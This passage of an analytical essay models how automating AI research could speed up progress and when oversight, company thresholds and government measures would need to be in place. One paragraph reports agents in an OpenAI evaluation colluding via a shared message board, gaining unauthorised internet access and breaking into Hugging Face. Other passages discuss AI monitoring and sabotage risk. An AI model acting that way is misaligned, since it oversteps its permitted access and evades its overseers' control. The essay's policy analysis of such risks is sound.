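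Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, improving a model's main training process takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out quickly if nothing else changes. Forethought argues that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make it three times as fast and still use ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that this would speed up progress but expects training time to reach a minimum.

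Such a minimum would matter less in practice than in theory. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good as the last, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 25% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, AI would become infinitely good after four years. If no generation can take less than a month, AI would be about 4,000 times better after four years and then double every month. Ord expects a similar pattern of acceleration followed by very fast but steady exponential growth, and then a plateau as AI approaches whatever limit applies.

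### Smooth, sudden, stepwise or capped

The models also differ in when the acceleration would become visible. Suppose AI labour starts equal to human labour and quadruples every year. People have to do half the tasks at first, and this share halves every year until year 5, when AI can do everything. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Year | Human-only share | Average-skill | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0, people can move | σ = 0, people stay put |
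|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 4.9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 17 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 65 | 57 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 257 | 215 | 32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 1,025 | 1,025 | 1,025 | 1,025 |

In the average-skill model, research effort rises smoothly, and growth in the first few years predicts later growth well. At σ = 0.5, effort follows almost the same path, even though tasks are complements. In the strictest weakest-link case, research effort stays flat for four years and then rises a thousandfold. If people can move to the tasks not yet automated, effort doubles each year until the last, when it rises 32-fold.

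The sudden jump happens only if AI takes over the last tasks all at once. If the human-only share kept halving after year 4 and never reached zero, research effort at σ = 0 with people free to move between tasks would keep doubling every year. If people had to do the last 3.1% permanently, research effort would stay at 32 times the human level. Progress would then slow in percentage terms, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effort stayed the same. At σ = 0.5 the cap would be 1,024 times the human level, high enough that a great deal could happen before anyone noticed the cap.

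The apple-picking model predicts that progress comes in steps, with a burst after each new AI model. Steps alone would not be good evidence for the apple-picking model, because Ord's generation times produce them even if extra AI workers are always useful. A laboratory has to finish training each AI model before benefiting from it. A better test is whether extra agents stop finding improvements between releases.

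Scarce experiment compute could limit the speed-up on all of these paths. Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weight, σ between them is 0.5 and the supply of chips is fixed. In year 4, research labour would be 257 times the human level under the average-skill model and 32 times under the weakest-link model with people free to move. The pace of progress would still differ by less than 3%, because both would be close to the limit of twice the original pace.

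## When would oversight have to be in place under each model?

Oversight of AI research includes a company's own checks on its AI systems, evaluations by outsiders with access to the company, and governments' powers to demand information, set conditions or stop a project. All of these take time to set up. A company can change its code-review rules in a day, but METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, more than two months after the report. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in their September 2026 policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that legal and institutional safeguards can take years. Work on each kind of oversight therefore has to start by a different date to be ready in time. The models differ on when the world will need oversight and whether anyone would know that date in advance.

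### When one measure can set the date

In an average-skill model, the pace of progress depends on total research labour, so a general measure of AI ability shows how close the danger is. A government could choose a level of ability, follow the trend and have oversight ready before AI reaches that level. In a tentative extrapolation, Chan and colleagues assume that AI's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI could be doing research projects that take several months by mid-2028.

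The number of AI workers might not build up slowly after that. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so expert-level AI with today's running costs would give the company a workforce of about 20 million. They say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The same chips also serve customers, but using just 1% of them for research would provide 20,000 AI researchers even at the lowest estimate, while leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

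They also estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, if the returns to software research stayed at their historical average and nothing else slowed progress. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This calculation sets λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, at 1.4, above its usual range of zero to one. With the same returns, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months at λ = 1 and 44 months at λ = 0.5.

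Outside evaluators would struggle to keep up if AI progress ran at ten times today's speed. By the end of a two-month review, the model would be as outdated as a 20-month-old model is today.

OpenAI has proposed a general measure of this kind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text, but it has not proposed a specific level.

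A general measure can still give the wrong date, because time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are much longer than the ones companies report for their own work. Perplexity has the further problem that a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at choosing experiments.

### When people hold the last tasks

In the strictest weakest-link model, progress speeds up only when AI takes over the last task, so measuring overall progress would not provide advance warning. That would require tracking which tasks people still do.

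Oversight may get harder during the long quiet period, even though that period seems to leave plenty of time for preparation. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in research have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Checks would be easier to set up while people still understand most of the work.

Human review is also one of the slow tasks, and the benefit of removing it grows as AI takes over the rest. Suppose review takes 10% of researchers' time before AI. Halving that time would speed up research by about 5%. Once AI does everything else almost instantly, people spend all their time on review, and halving it doubles the speed of research. Anthropic, where human code review has already become a bottleneck, would have a strong reason to cut review if a competitor did so first.

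The last step to full automation may therefore be a management decision rather than a technical advance. This makes its timing hard to forecast but fairly easy to regulate. A rule could require a company to get outside approval before it stops human review of, say, changes to how it trains its next model.

Companies can also use AI to do the checking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If that overhead applied to all of a laboratory's research computing, the laboratory would lose a sixth of its useful capacity. This would slow research far less than waiting for people to read everything. However, Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and note that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

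In the apple-picking model, by contrast, progress comes in bursts after each new AI model, so checks have to be ready before a company starts using the new AI model in its own research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but much of the burst could be over by then.

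### How much warning would there be?

The task-by-task model allows a rough calculation of the warning time. Suppose AI labour is plentiful, so only the tasks left to people limit research. The warning time runs from when research effort reaches twice what the human researchers could do alone, a change a company should notice, to when it reaches 100 times that level. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, 100 times the labour with the same chips makes progress about 13 times as fast, so a year's progress takes about a month.

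With AI labour plentiful, research effort equals the ceiling set by the human-only share of tasks, (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Going from 2 to 100 is a 50-fold increase, so

number of times the human-only share must halve = (1 − σ) × log₂ 50

The human-only share halves 5.6 times as it falls from 50% to 1% at σ = 0, and 2.8 times as it falls from 71% to 10% at σ = 0.5. In Tadepalli's model, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, and the index for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer is 1.31, so the human-only share halves every 131 ÷ 1.31 = 100 days. The warning time is then about 19 months at σ = 0 and 9 months at σ = 0.5.

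There is less warning when bottlenecks are weaker, because abundant automated work can then partly make up for scarce human work, so each newly automated task adds more to research effort.

The speed of automation matters even more than σ:

| Assumption | Time for the human-only share to halve | Warning at σ = 0 | Warning at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's central figures | 100 days | 19 months | 9 months |
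| Time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 84 days | 16 months | 8 months |
| Fixed chips, so only software lengthens the horizon | 217 days | 40 months | 20 months |
| Long tasks are more common (index of 0.52) | 252 days | 47 months | 23 months |
| Anthropic's reported share, March to August 2026 | About a year | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |

The last row uses company data instead of test tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in those five months. The remaining share fell from 99% to 74%, and at that rate would halve in about a year. I take little comfort from this, because two points early in a rapid rise are weak evidence of the later pace.

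The calculation also assumes that people move freely to the tasks that remain. If they can't, the warning at σ = 0.5 lengthens from 9 to 19 months on Tadepalli's figures, and the warning at σ = 0 disappears. The warning would be longer if the remaining tasks got harder to automate, or if checking AI's work became a large new task for people.

Even the longer warnings are short for a government. A country that needs two years to pass a law and staff an inspectorate would have to start 5 months before research effort doubled to be ready by the end of the 19-month warning, and 15 months before for the 9-month one.

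### The companies' thresholds

Leading AI companies have published thresholds at which they will strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in July 2026, and its models can cross it in two ways. The first is if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is if the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected to, with automation plausibly a major cause and further acceleration likely to result. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold.

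The replacement test fits a weakest-link model, because a single task that only people can do keeps AI from passing it. In the strictest version of that model, AI would pass the test just as progress jumped, which would be too late to prepare. The doubling test fits an average-skill model and should give earlier warning.

Anthropic's July revision narrowed the doubling test so that AI does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might continue. This makes sense for a test meant to detect runaway progress, but AI could take over most of the research while ideas got harder to find, leaving the pace almost unchanged. AI would then not cross the threshold, even though people would understand much less of the work.

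OpenAI's test is harder to meet. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards even during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. According to the online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one sign that a model has reached this threshold for self-improvement is that progress between model generations runs at five times the earlier pace for several months.

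Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with a fixed stock of chips, shows how much of the warning each test would use up:

| Event | Research effort, compared with people alone | Time left until 100 times, at σ = 0 | Time left, at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort doubles | 2 times | 19 months | 9 months |
| Pace of progress doubles (Anthropic) | 3.5 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| Pace of progress rises fivefold (OpenAI) | 19 times | 8 months | 4 months |

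If OpenAI waited four months to confirm that a fivefold pace was sustained, it would have four months left at σ = 0 and none at σ = 0.5. By the essay's estimate, about three years of ordinary progress could build up before the test was met. That is right if "several months" means about seven, but if it means three, only 15 months of progress would build up.

Both tests could also fail to register full automation, because scarce experiment compute might keep the pace from even doubling.

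The essay suggests a simpler rule of halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. At the current pace, the horizon would take about eleven months to grow from one working week to two months. Outsiders could check the rule, which is an advantage because, according to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation without any external evaluators. But the rule relies on a single measure of ability, and METR's tasks may not represent the decisions that limit research progress.

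Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant acceleration also concerns the overall pace. Such a test is a poor early warning, because a modest speed-up can go undetected in a capability index for a long time.

Even a clear numerical threshold is hard to apply, as Anthropic's experience shows. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out its research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In July, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not meet the acceleration test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident by August, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR's October estimate was close to the threshold of two, but too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed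 it.

Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, but crossing it doesn't automatically trigger a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at the research threshold to pursuing the goals in its public safety roadmap, which include keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work. An outside expert must also review its risk report if the public version leaves out important information.

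Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such a case and it can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful competitor, where the pressure to cut human review would be greatest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

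Another of Anthropic's thresholds may suit a weakest-link world better. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains later systems. AI systems can meet these conditions while people still do the hardest research tasks and overall progress looks ordinary. The company then has to report on the systems' capabilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them.

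### Risks that arrive before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while making some of its risks arrive sooner. A product is useful only if every link in the chain works, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else might do little for economic growth, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

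The arithmetic of the O-ring model favours the attacker. An attacker who tries 50 systems that each resist 99% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding against at least one.

Defenders have bottlenecks too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that fixing them then became the slow step. Chan and colleagues write that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

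Events in 2026 support the idea that serious risks can come before full research automation. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately set up a shared message board, and agents gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any bad actor directing them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It paused because of a strong skill in one area, while people at OpenAI still set its research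 priorities.

For dangers like these, the deadline for oversight depends on AI's strongest skills, even if the deadline for runaway progress depends on its weakest.

### What governments could do in advance

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from several universities and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in a policy paper that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. They say governments should therefore prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Their three priorities are finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one.

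They find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest that companies send governments and outside auditors standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast the research is progressing, what holds it back, and who supervises the AI. Governments could also require outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or place auditors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Resident auditors would be especially useful under a weakest-link model, because they could see which tasks people still did and notice when a company stopped reviewing AI's work.

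To constrain an explosion, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or require adequate monitoring before a company expands its automated research. They could also agree with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. The paper recommends that countries share information about incidents, negotiate agreements and rehearse a crisis in war games.

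Preparing society includes emergency plans for large job losses or loss of control over AI, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and legal safeguards to stop governments from misusing AI. Many of these measures are worth having even if progress stays slow, so their timing depends less on the choice of model.

OpenAI supports part of this agenda. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for AI companies and governments to pace development together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This requirement doesn't depend on forecasting when the pace will change, so it would work under any of the models.

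### A pause that others can verify

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The company expects it would join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also paused in a way everyone could verify.

A coordinated pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front.

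The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with Anthropic's warning but argues that the company understates the risks of the technology and the barriers to controlling it.

How hard it would be to verify a pause depends partly on how easily research labour can substitute for experiment compute (σ). If experiments are the bottleneck, a secret project needs many chips, and inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. If AI labour can make up for scarce compute, a smaller hidden cluster could get much further. Banning large training runs would still let developers improve existing models without training new ones from scratch.

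### The case for waiting

Some evidence suggests there is time to learn more before making rules. If the human-only share of research takes a year to halve, as Anthropic's figures for March to August imply, the warning period lasts three to six years. Scarce compute could slow progress further. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, and that physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow its effects on the world. AI could also speed up safety research. However, slower progress could delay medical cures.

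Early rules can also lock in the wrong measures. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company concluded that AI with these capabilities at the level it had first chosen didn't require the stronger safeguards. It also abandoned testing every three months, because the schedule led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It has since changed its definition of the research threshold several times. A law based on any of these versions would have been harder to correct than a company policy. Chan and colleagues add that badly designed powers could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

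These objections are strongest against rules that fix a technical threshold or a list of tests. They are weaker against requirements to keep records and give inspectors access, which would help correct a badly chosen threshold later. Each year of waiting also makes it harder to measure how fast research would go without AI, because many developers already refuse to do part of their work without it. Anthropic's doubling test depends on that measurement.
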